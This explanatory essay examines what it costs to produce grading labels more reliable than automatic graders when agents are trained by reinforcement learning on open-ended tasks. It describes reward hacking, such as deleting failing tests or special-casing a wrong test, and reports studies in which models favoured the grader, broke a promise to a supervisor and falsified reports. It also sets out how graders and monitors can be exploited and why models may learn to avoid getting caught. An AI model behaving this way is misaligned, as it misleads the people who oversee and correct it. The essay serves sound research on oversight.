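# What it costs to get labels better than the training grader on open-ended tasks

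## Why a grader's score can differ from the intended outcome

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use this method heavily for AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or searching the web. Developers do not have time to check whether each of many thousands of attempts did the job, so an automatic grader scores them, and the model learns from the grader's judgments instead of the developers'.

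A grader's score sometimes differs from the intended outcome. Finding those cases, or training on them, requires a more reliable judgement of the work than the grader's. Researchers call this a strong label or gold label. It costs more than a grader's score, and the cost matters most for open-ended tasks, where no short answer key exists.

### Episodes, scores and updates

An episode is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the point where the grader scores it. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in one episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on the motives that training could produce in a model, gives the standard formula for how much credit each action receives:

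$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can give later rewards less weight. The sum $G_t$, called the "return", sets how strongly training reinforces the action at step $t$. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, so every action in the episode gets the same credit. The formula doesn't depend on what the developer intended, so if an agent writes forty good functions and then deletes a failing test, a high final score reinforces the deletion along with the functions.

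The owners of an online shop might ask an agent to replace its caching layer, which stores copies of pages or database results so that the shop doesn't have to recompute them for every visitor. The job would take an engineer about a week. The owners' grader combines a test suite, which runs the new code and checks its answers, with an AI judge, a second language model that reads the code and scores it against a rubric. The rubric is a written list of criteria, such as clear naming and adequate documentation. The intended outcome is faster pages, correct data, and code that still works and that engineers can maintain three months later. The grader scores the code on the day the agent finishes, so its score can only be a prediction of how the code will hold up over those three months.

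Suppose the agent writes a cache that doesn't discard stored prices when a sale ends. If no test changes a price partway through, the code passes the test suite, the AI judge approves it because it looks tidy, and customers see the wrong prices a week later. This is a false pass, where the grader accepts work that misses the intended outcome. In a false fail, the grader rejects work that achieves the intended outcome. For example, an old test might reject a sound cache because it stores data in a new format and the test checks for the old one. Researchers have measured how often real test suites and AI judges make both mistakes. In training, a false fail pushes the model away from one good solution, while a false pass encourages it to repeat a flawed one.

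Reward hacking is the active search for false passes. An agent might read the shop's speed test, notice that it always requests the same twelve product pages, and preload those twelve. This can happen without the model planning it, because over thousands of episodes some attempts happen to exploit a gap in the grader, and the training updates make those attempts more common. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) lists milder forms that appear when developers train chatbots against a reward model, which stands in for human preferences: sycophancy, overlong answers, and answers that are more convincing but no more accurate.

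### Two models with the same score

A model that pursues the intended outcome and a reward-seeker, a model that pursues the high score itself, do the same thing most of the time. If the tests check that the shop displays correct prices, both write code that displays correct prices, and both get the same score and the same update. A developer can't tell them apart by looking at the work and the score, and running more episodes of this kind wouldn't help.

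An older video game experiment had the same structure. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Collecting the coin and running right can be distinguished only in a level where the coin is somewhere else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses this experiment to illustrate how a model can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

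The grader equivalent of moving the coin is a decorrelated episode, in which a high score and the intended outcome require different behaviour. A loophole alone does not make an episode decorrelated, because a reward-seeker may well build an honest cache if that also earns full marks. Suppose instead that one of the shop's tests is wrong and checks for a price the shop no longer charges, so honest work fails it. A model that pursues the intended outcome leaves the test failing and reports the mistake, whereas a reward-seeker adds a special case that returns the old price.

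The grader cannot label such an episode because its score is in doubt, and a second judge of similar quality helps less than one might expect. Suppose the grader is wrong on 2% of episodes and a human reviewer is independently wrong on 5%. Over 1,000 episodes they will disagree about 68 times, and the grader will be wrong in only 19 of those cases. Changing the scores to match the reviewer would therefore add more errors than it fixed. If the reviewer's error rate were 0.5%, there would be about 25 disagreements, and the grader would be wrong in 20 of them.

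Developers also need good labels to check for reward hacking. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from misaligned AI, suggests holding some high-quality oversight out of training and using it only for checking. A model that does well with the grader and badly on the held-out check is probably reward hacking. That result does not prove that the model is a reward-seeker, because a model with very different long-term aims might also hack the grader to keep training from changing it. The check works only if it stays out of training, so developers who train on all their good labels lose their means of noticing the problem.

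### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Another way to separate the two kinds of model is to create the conflict artificially. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper behind that post, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this by changing what a model believes about its grader. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. A belief here is information the model has absorbed that affects its behaviour. The study defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

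Reading the model's written reasoning would be easier, but a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt can also fail, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, the model decided the stated preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership.

The researchers therefore planted the beliefs by fine-tuning, or further training, on documents written as though the invented facts were true. They generated roughly 4,600 documents for each set of facts, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one fake screencast script, solutions that use list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, pass code-quality checks 96% of the time.

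A single planted belief turned out to be ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes list comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. So the researchers set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers some feature $f$ and that a rival authority $D$ prefers the opposite. Another copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of outputs that have the feature, the measure is

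$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means that the grader influences the output more than the rival does. For averages over several features, the paper converts the rates to log-odds, because a feature that already appears in nearly every output has little room to rise. The rivals were the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictitious EU law. The features were matters of taste: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or stopping at once.

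The main subject was OpenAI's o3. The team fine-tuned four checkpoints (saved copies of the model) in 36 different ways each. The checkpoints came from successive stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three rivals. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed much less, which counts against the idea that later checkpoints simply absorb planted documents better. The growth in the grader's gap was clear on short Python problems and mixed on a set of agentic programming exercises.

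The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the task. When the documents taught a late checkpoint that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% when the preferences were swapped. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. The late checkpoint had broken the promise at a rate close to 87% before any fine-tuning, so the documents changed its behavior mainly when they taught it that the grader valued honesty. A second evaluation, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

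The team checked whether the gap measures what it is supposed to by testing it on models whose leanings were known. Redwood Research had trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that rewarded editing the test files, and both learned to do it. On list comprehensions, the mean gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had developed the stronger tendency to cheat.

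The team also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority each time. But on three other evaluations, the copy trained to please the user leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy and note that the original model already leaned the same way. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

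### Limits and objections

The evidence for a rise comes from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks, which are very different from a week's work on a shop. Fine-tuning also produces a new model, and the team did not compare it broadly with the original on unrelated prompts. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, members of the team report that models sometimes failed to recall the planted facts during a task, even when they could state them on request. They suspect that this is worse on agentic work. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from the far more worrying case of a model that seeks approval now in order to do something else later.

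The pseudonymous vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, since it may only mean that the documents need more work. That is a fair defence, but it also means the method cannot show that a model lacks the effect.

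Readers who discussed the paper online raised other doubts. Some expected future models to recognise planted documents, which the team also considers possible. Another suggested that the o3 checkpoints, which had no safety training, might have deferred to OpenAI's leadership over the grader if they had been safety-trained. The same reader thought a leadership decree about quotation marks was an odd thing to obey anyway. However, gpt-oss-120b had been through safety training before its release and still tended to favour the grader. Another complaint was that the transcripts were cherry-picked. The paper labels them as cherry-picked and also reports totals. On evaluations that targeted reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at it in 39–42%.

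A broader objection comes from people who work with these models daily and almost never see them cheat. They argue that a model that chased a score in every conversation would be nearly useless for unscored tasks such as discussing software design. On this view, reward-seeking appears in settings that look graded, and most of the bad habits users notice are fixed reflexes left over from training. Others reply that they regularly see cheating in ordinary coding work. Still others think supervision matters more than whether a task looks graded, and that long unattended runs go wrong more often than short ones with frequent corrections. Højmark and colleagues' account is compatible with all these views because it treats reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. The shop job is at risk whether appearance or supervision matters more, because it has a visible test suite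 and a long stretch of unattended work.

Whether newer models are better or worse depends on what one counts. OpenAI found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during the capabilities training of o3 and newer models, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on such reasoning. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Both findings can be true because, as Højmark and colleagues explain, a model may skip difficult tests out of habit without reasoning about a grader, and a reward-seeker may behave well without hacking anything.

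Critics also object to the word "intended". They argue that if the shop's owners never mentioned maintainability, they can hardly accuse the agent of cheating when it delivers a fast cache with unreadable code. This objection matters for labelling because even a careful judge cannot label an episode against an outcome that nobody has stated.

Even if the outcome were written down, the grader gap would not supply the label, because it describes a model's tendency across a class of tasks and cannot identify which finished cache shows customers the wrong prices. It also does not correct the training. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* points out that developers cannot reward a model for not trying to get a high reward. They can change the score on episodes where the grader was wrong. A reward-seeker might then pursue the new score, and how much harm that does depends on how closely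 the label tracks the intended outcome.

The shop's owners could get such a label in four ways. They could run the new cache for three months and count the wrong prices, slow pages and hours of repair. They could pay an experienced engineer to read the code and try to break it. They could write new tests that the agent hasn't seen, or specify exactly what the cache must guarantee and have a machine check a proof that it does. Or they could give a human reviewer an AI assistant that looks for flaws and presents the evidence, and let the reviewer decide.

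## What makes one label stronger than another

The shop's owners could get four verdicts on the same cache, and some may conflict. A verdict deserves more trust than the grader's if it is wrong less often about the intended outcome, if its errors fall on different episodes from the grader's, and if it stays accurate when a model trains to exploit it. A strong label has all three properties, but a label can have some without the others. An engineer who relies on the grader's test suite may judge most caches correctly and still miss the expired sale price, because the tests never change a price.

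### Counting disagreements

In the earlier example of a grader that is wrong on 2% of episodes and a reviewer who is independently wrong on 5%, only 28% of their disagreements are grader errors. To see where the 28% comes from, let $g$ be the grader's error rate, $r$ the reviewer's, and $b$ the share of episodes on which both are wrong. With pass-or-fail verdicts, two judges disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so

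$$\text{share of disagreements that are grader errors} = \frac{g-b}{(g-b)+(r-b)}$$

If the errors are independent, they overlap on $b = g \times r$ of episodes, here 0.1%, and the formula gives 1.9/6.8. The result is above one half only when the reviewer is more accurate than the grader, however much their errors overlap. But disagreements expose the grader's errors on only $g-b$ of episodes, so a large overlap leaves most of those errors hidden. If the reviewer missed everything that the grader missed, the two would still disagree on 3% of episodes, and the grader would be right in all of them.

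A majority vote among three independent reviewers does much better, but each label costs three times as much. The vote is wrong only when at least two reviewers err, which happens on $3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3$, or about 0.7%, of episodes. It disagrees with the grader on 2.7% of episodes, and about 74% of those disagreements are grader errors. A single reviewer could do even better on episodes where the grader is unreliable. If the grader is wrong on 30% of them, 89% of the reviewer's disagreements with it are grader errors. A reviewer who is less accurate than the grader over a whole training run can therefore be much more accurate on part of it.

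Voting doesn't correct errors that all the reviewers share. Suppose all three reviewers have the same wrong idea of when the shop's sales end, and this accounts for three of the five percentage points in each reviewer's error rate. The majority is then wrong on 3.1% of episodes, and only 39% of its disagreements with the grader are grader errors. If the reviewers share every error, that figure drops back to 28%, and the two extra reviews the owners paid for don't improve the labels.

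AI judges are close to this bad case. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, converted the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between the errors of $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) each made 400 choices between two answers and picked the better one 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three independent judges of the same accuracy would have reached about 98%. Using judges from several companies did not help, since errors correlated about as strongly across companies as among three Gemini models. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective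 number of independent judges but raised accuracy only from 90% to 91.5%, so more independence helps little when the added judges are less accurate.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same pattern in a panel of nine models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, depending on the dataset, while the corresponding figure for human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8. If the shop's grader includes an AI judge, a second AI judge is therefore a poor way to find the grader's mistakes.

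### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A judge's error rate describes the work it has seen so far, but training shifts the model's work toward whatever the judge rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, concludes that the damage depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

Models tolerate random errors surprisingly well. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a test, compared with 75.9% after clean training. If errors are random, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks by the factor

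$$J = 1 - (\text{false pass rate}) - (\text{false fail rate})$$

With 40% of rewards reversed, $J$ is 0.2, so right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones. This tolerance has limits, since another model collapsed with 30% reversed, where $J$ is 0.4.

Systematic errors can be far more destructive. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested graders with deliberate flaws on arithmetic problems. When the grader wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small. The third property of a strong label therefore mostly concerns how predictable its errors are. An agent can learn little from the mistakes of an experienced engineer who overlooks a different thing in each review, but if the engineer never opens the configuration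 files, the agent can learn to hide shortcuts there.

A developer cannot find such errors by studying the grader's own record. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this by comparing two possible worlds, one in which every answer the grader accepts is right and one in which some are wrong. The prompts, answers and scores are identical, so no analysis of them can reveal which world the developer is in. The researchers then trained a small model to replace digits in a sequence, using a grader that checked only the last two. The grader accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers, although its accuracy was only 2.2%. When they audited a random quarter of accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, accuracy rose to 95.2%. The audits were never wrong, which real reviewers cannot match.

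### The Qwen Team's three criteria

The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, proposes a different set of criteria in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Scalability is whether judgements can be produced cheaply enough for training, faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent they capture, and robustness is whether they hold up on unusual inputs and under pressure from a stronger model. Faithfulness and robustness correspond roughly to accuracy and resistance to exploitation, while scalability concerns cost rather than strength. The Qwen Team has no criterion for shared errors, perhaps because it is choosing a grader. A developer who wants to correct an existing grader has to consider shared errors as well.

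The team argues that most existing methods meet only two of the three criteria of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they check only a small part of the intent. AI judges are scalable and faithful but can be exploited. Expert review is faithful and robust but does not scale.

The evidence on unit tests supports the complaint about intent. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written patches that had passed a popular coding benchmark's automated tests. About half were not good enough to merge, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. The claim that tests are robust is harder to defend. In the Qwen Team's own experiment, 29% of a model's attempts on three benchmarks passed the tests but also triggered a monitor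 for suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the original fix. Tests became fairly robust only after the team added the monitor.

AI judges match people less closely than the team's summary suggests, at least on single pieces of work. The team's own judge of web pages ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons. Such a judge is useful for a leaderboard but poor at labelling individual episodes. High agreement can also mislead when failures are rare. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on analysing microscope images, an AI judge agreed with an expert on 97% of the 221 most important checklist items, but caught only four of the eight that the expert had failed.

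Expert review has the strongest case for meeting two of the criteria, but it may not meet either. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts who compared the same deliverables agreed 71% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer out of two and the experts erred independently, each would be wrong about 18% of the time, compared with 5% in the example above. Experts' judgments also change with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code. Their approval rate rose from 28% in their earliest reviews to 42% in their latest, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The researchers acknowledge that the code may have improved, but approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The AI was not even being trained on these reviewers' judgments. *Automated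 alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that training on human feedback makes work look correct to its judges, and that AI errors may not resemble the human errors that reviewers know how to spot.

So "two out of three" overrates every method. The Qwen Team's broader conclusion, that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, fits the evidence better. The team also experimented with users' reactions and with an autonomous evaluator for long tasks.

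### What a label costs

Each label needs an episode to judge. If training has already produced the shop's cache, that episode takes no extra work, but somebody has to design a decorrelated episode, and a week-long task uses a lot of computing time. Then someone must reach a verdict. In *GDPval*, one expert did the task to provide something to compare with, and another then took over an hour on average to make each comparison.

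Settling disputes between labellers adds more work than one might expect. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people each labelled the same 120 episodes on three questions. They disagreed on at least one question in 62 episodes and settled those in a meeting, writing a justification for each decision. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a longer process, in which a senior expert settles ordinary disputes and a larger group of experts votes on those that persist.

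For the shop, suppose two engineers each spend four hours on a cache at $120 an hour, and a senior colleague needs two more hours in the half of cases where they disagree. The average label takes nine hours and costs $1,080. If only ten engineers know the shop's code well enough, and each can spare four hours a week, they have 2,000 hours over a 50-week year, enough for about 220 labels. A larger budget would not buy many more until the shop trained new people.

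Labels from real-world outcomes, by contrast, can be cheap but slow to arrive. Counting wrong prices after three months might cost a few dollars, but a shop that runs one cache at a time gets only four such labels a year. Each label also describes the agent as it was three months earlier. Price per label and labels per year are therefore separate limits, and a method can meet one while falling far short of the other.

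Qualified people are hard to find, even for well-known projects. METR recruited maintainers by unsolicited email and found four, who covered three of the benchmark's twelve projects.

### Training on a label and measuring with it

A developer can use a strong label as a reward or hold it back to check the result. A label used as a reward becomes part of the grader, so a reward-seeking model can aim at it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce a model with the right aims, and a test passes 90% of those models and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 trained models, 90 good ones and 90 bad ones pass. If the developer runs the test only at the end and discards every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good.

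If the developer instead trains models to pass the test, and a bad model needs only a small change to pass, training will probably make that change, and the chance that a passing model is good stays near 10%. The essay presents the 10% figure as an intuition, since nobody can be sure how training would get a model to pass. Holding the test back means training more models, because only 18% pass. The developer must train between five and six on average to get one that does.

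Readers pointed out that the ideas may well succeed or fail together, in which case resampling achieves little. A weak test also achieves little. If 1% of models are good and good models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is good to about 2%. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* objects to the sharp line between training on an indicator and keeping it in reserve. Ordinary training objectives already contain many rough indicators of good behaviour, and some are more useful in training while others are more useful in reserve. That seems right, though a developer still needs to keep something in reserve.

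The Qwen Team used the same monitor to penalise certain behaviours and to measure the penalty's effect. After the penalty, the share of attempts that passed the tests while triggering the monitor fell from 29% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40% to 61%. These figures show that the model largely stopped doing what the monitor detects, but a developer would need a separate check to learn whether the model had found other shortcuts.

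Even a perfect label does not fully control what a model learns from it. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* prompted a model to favour passing tests, kept only the answers that solved the problem honestly, and trained models on those answers without the prompt. GPT-4o then hacked more often than before. About a third of the written reasoning in the training data stated an intention to pass the tests, so the model probably learned from the reasoning as well as the honest result. GPT-4.1, which already hacked often, did so less after the same training.

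### Byrnes's objection to rewards for behaviour

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future brain-like AI, argues that better labels of the usual kind cannot solve the problem. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on a model's outward actions and their effects. All four of the shop's options fit this description, unless the AI assistant also inspects the model's internal workings.

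Byrnes argues that no label catches every violation, so a model that breaks a rule is penalized when the label detects it and rewarded when it doesn't. Training therefore reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" more consistently than "follow the rules", and over time the first motive comes to dominate. A better label catches more violations but leaves this asymmetry in place. Byrnes argues that setting traps doesn't remove it either, because a model that falls into one learns what a trap looks like. He compares the model to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes and would still walk out if the guards disappeared. His claim is about what a model would want to do and doesn't address whether it would have the opportunity.

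One reply is that today's models do not plot to escape. Byrnes answers that most of their competence comes from imitating text, and that he expects trouble once reinforcement learning supplies most of it. Another reply is that training rewards actions over short periods, so a scheme that succeeds years later gets no reward. Byrnes responds that people form plans much longer than any reward they have experienced, such as his ten-year-old's thirty-year career plan. He also worries that training meant to produce only short-term aims could produce long-term ones by accident, though he agreed with a critic that this worry alone justifies saying "this might happen", not "this is doomed". Others note that a model might also learn to fake whatever internal signs a different kind of reward was based on, so the objection may apply to every imperfect reward, and Byrnes partly agrees.

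Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, gave the most useful reply for labelling. In 2022 he said he was most optimistic about reinforcement learning on a reward function that gets smarter in parallel with the agent. Byrnes objected that AI assistants would miss things too, and might themselves be untrustworthy. A critic answered that the assistants need only be good enough that the agent cannot systematically exploit them, and that developers could start with trustworthy humans and use each checked assistant to help supervise the next. Byrnes conceded that this might keep a model from becoming very deceptive, but maintained that the model would still learn to want to avoid getting caught.

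The main question is whether a model can tell in advance where the label will still be wrong. The arithmetic experiments support the critic, since the models did not learn an unreliable trigger, but those models were not reasoning about who was watching them. A more capable agent might need to see only a few reviews to work out which parts of a codebase reviewers skip.

*VeriFine* (2026), a method for training models to reason about physical tasks, applies Christiano's idea. The developers track the model on a fixed set of problems, using a separate judge built from human annotations. When progress stalls, or when rewards rise but results on that set don't improve, they collect the newest model's most uncertain and consequential outputs and use them to improve the judge. This approach needs new strong labels continually, because labels of an earlier model's outputs may not cover the ways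 the newest model exploits the reward.

### When the right verdict is unclear

All the arithmetic so far depends on each episode having a correct verdict. Suppose the shop's owners asked only for faster pages, and the new cache makes pages faster but sometimes shows stock levels that are a minute old. One engineer fails it because a customer could order a sold-out item. Another passes it because nobody asked for live stock levels. They agree on every fact, so neither has made an error that a third opinion could correct. A majority vote would only show which preference is more common among engineers.

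Qualified people often disagree in this way. The two annotators in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* found it hardest to agree on whether an agent had complied with a policy, although both had the policy in front of them. After a second round they agreed in 74% of cases, but mostly because both had begun to answer "compliant" more often. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training looked for major errors in the same data analyses, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.30. Analyses that reached different conclusions often passed review, which suggests some questions have several defensible answers.

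The owners can settle part of this themselves by stating the outcome they intended. They could ask reviewers separate questions about prices, speed and maintainability, and allow "unclear" as an answer. The expert in *BIABench* skipped 15% of items. Persistent disagreement is also a reason to rewrite the standard, as the developers in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* do.

A clearer standard creates a new problem if the agent is graded on requirements it never saw. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of a coding benchmark in which five engineers reviewed each suspicious task. The company estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, some because hidden tests enforced requirements that the instructions left out and no one could reasonably infer. If the owners later decide that stock levels must be live, they should add that requirement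 to future requests and not mark the old cache as a failure.

Reviewers still disagree somewhat even when they know the standard. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their own projects had once merged, although they rated the average patch as about 90% of the way to acceptable. METR therefore divided its results by 68%, so a model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% scored 50%. This gives a fairer average over many patches, but a developer cannot use it to tell which rejections were matters of taste.

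## Waiting for real-world outcomes

The shop's owners could run the new cache for three months and see how the code holds up instead of guessing. But if the cache shows wrong prices, they would find out only by letting customers see them.

To train on such an outcome, a developer stores the episode with every action the agent took, waits, looks up the result, turns it into a reward and updates the model. Most training software is designed for rewards that arrive within minutes, so much of the engineering work is storing unfinished episodes and matching each one to the right result later.

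### FutureWorld's daily cycle

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran this cycle every day on forecasts. The system collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. A language model removes questions that are impossible to check, trivial or unsafe to publish. About 2,047 questions a day remain, and the system picks 500 that cover many subjects and aren't too similar.

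At 20:00 the agent receives questions that should have an answer by the next day. It must search the web at least once before it states a probability $\hat p$. The system saves the searches, the pages they returned and the forecast. At 20:30 the next evening, a separate program for each source looks up the result $z$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and fills in the reward:

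$$r = -(\hat p - z)^2$$

The squared error $(\hat p - z)^2$ is called the Brier score, and lower scores are better. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 by answering 70% and 0.30 by answering 100%.

This process uses no human labelers, and the training ran on two graphics processors. But over five days, the system found no usable answer to 36% of the questions, because a source had not published yet or the event had been postponed or cancelled. It discarded those questions, which left roughly 320 labels a day. Discarding them could also skew what the model learns, because events that run late may differ from events that run on time. For a separate benchmark, the team waits two days instead of one and gets more answers.

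The team trained three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. It then tested the original models and every daily checkpoint on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, while Brier scores and calibration errors fell. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) Some of this improvement could come from learning the answer format, since an invalid answer earned the lowest possible reward. But all three models also improved on a benchmark with multiple-choice and numerical questions, and on some days a trained model beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

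The agents could also read betting sites while researching a question. Han and colleagues list this as an open problem, because a model might score well by finding the crowd's forecast and repeating it. The label would still be correct, but the developer might have wanted the model to learn something else.

### Training on events that have already happened

In forecasting, a developer can avoid the wait by using last year's events. The developer shows the model only what was public before they happened and scores its forecasts immediately. Lightning Rod Labs, a company that generates training data from news, published two papers on this approach.

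Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, collected 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and generated another 100,000 automatically. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model, giving it news headlines from before each forecast date. They tested it on 1,265 later questions using the Brier score, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The trained model scored 0.190 when the researchers combined seven of its forecasts for each question, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Polymarket's prices did far better than any of the models, at 0.151.

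Training still went wrong with good outcome data. A standard algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of attempts at a question, which shrinks the penalty for rare but severe mistakes. With that algorithm, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the rescaling, that share fell to 8%, but the model sometimes switched to Chinese in mid-sentence or wrote gibberish. The researchers used the outcome to score only the final number, so they had to add an automatic check on the text.

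*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on 5,120 examples to forecast events from a few days to several weeks ahead. On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and cut the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters had a Brier score of 0.211. The gain was smaller on 500 automatically generated questions, where the Brier score improved from 0.243 to 0.198.

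The "real-world outcomes" in this second study are labels from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which used later news to classify whether each event had happened. It can misread an article, but it was not given the forecasts, so the forecaster could not influence its labels, and its mistakes should mostly act as random noise.

The shortcut works only if the developer completely hides each outcome from the model before it makes a forecast. The 2025 team used another model to find news stories that revealed a result, and it showed the forecaster each question only once, because the forecaster learned the answers on a second pass. In the 2026 study, every event used for training finished after the cutoff for the model's existing training data. A newer model's training data includes more recent news, so each release makes some past events unusable, and developers have to wait for new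 events to replace them.

### Why acting is harder than forecasting

The temperature in Dallas does not depend on anyone's forecast, so once a developer knows it, they can use it to score every possible forecast, including ones the model never gave. Training relies on this when it compares four forecasts of the same event, and it is also why old events are useful. The shop's sales, however, can depend on which cache it runs, so it cannot use last year's sales to score a cache that nobody was running then.

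When an agent acts, the owners see what happened afterward, but not what would have happened otherwise. If sales rise in the three months after the new cache goes live, the cache may have helped, or a competitor may have closed. The owners can compare the two caches by sending a random half of visitors to the old one, but that doesn't work for every outcome, since engineers can't easily repair the code for only half the visitors. The agent can also affect what evidence the owners receive, because customers who leave over a slow page rarely file a complaint. Simulated businesses avoid both problems. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built one that can replay any morning with a different decision, described in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*.

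Outcomes also depend on luck, so even a perfectly recorded outcome can be weak evidence of the quality of the work. Suppose a well-designed cache has a 60% chance of getting through three months without a serious incident, and an ordinary one has a 50% chance. If half of all caches are well designed, an incident-free three months raises the probability that a particular cache is well designed from 50% to only about 55%.

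Many outcomes together say more. For two groups with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual formula for the number of outcomes needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual thresholds of a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 50% and 60%, the formula gives about 385 outcomes per group, or 770 in total. At four outcomes a year, the shop would need more than 190 years. A company that supplies caches to 770 shops could finish in three months. To tell 50% from 55% in the same time, it would need about four times as many shops.

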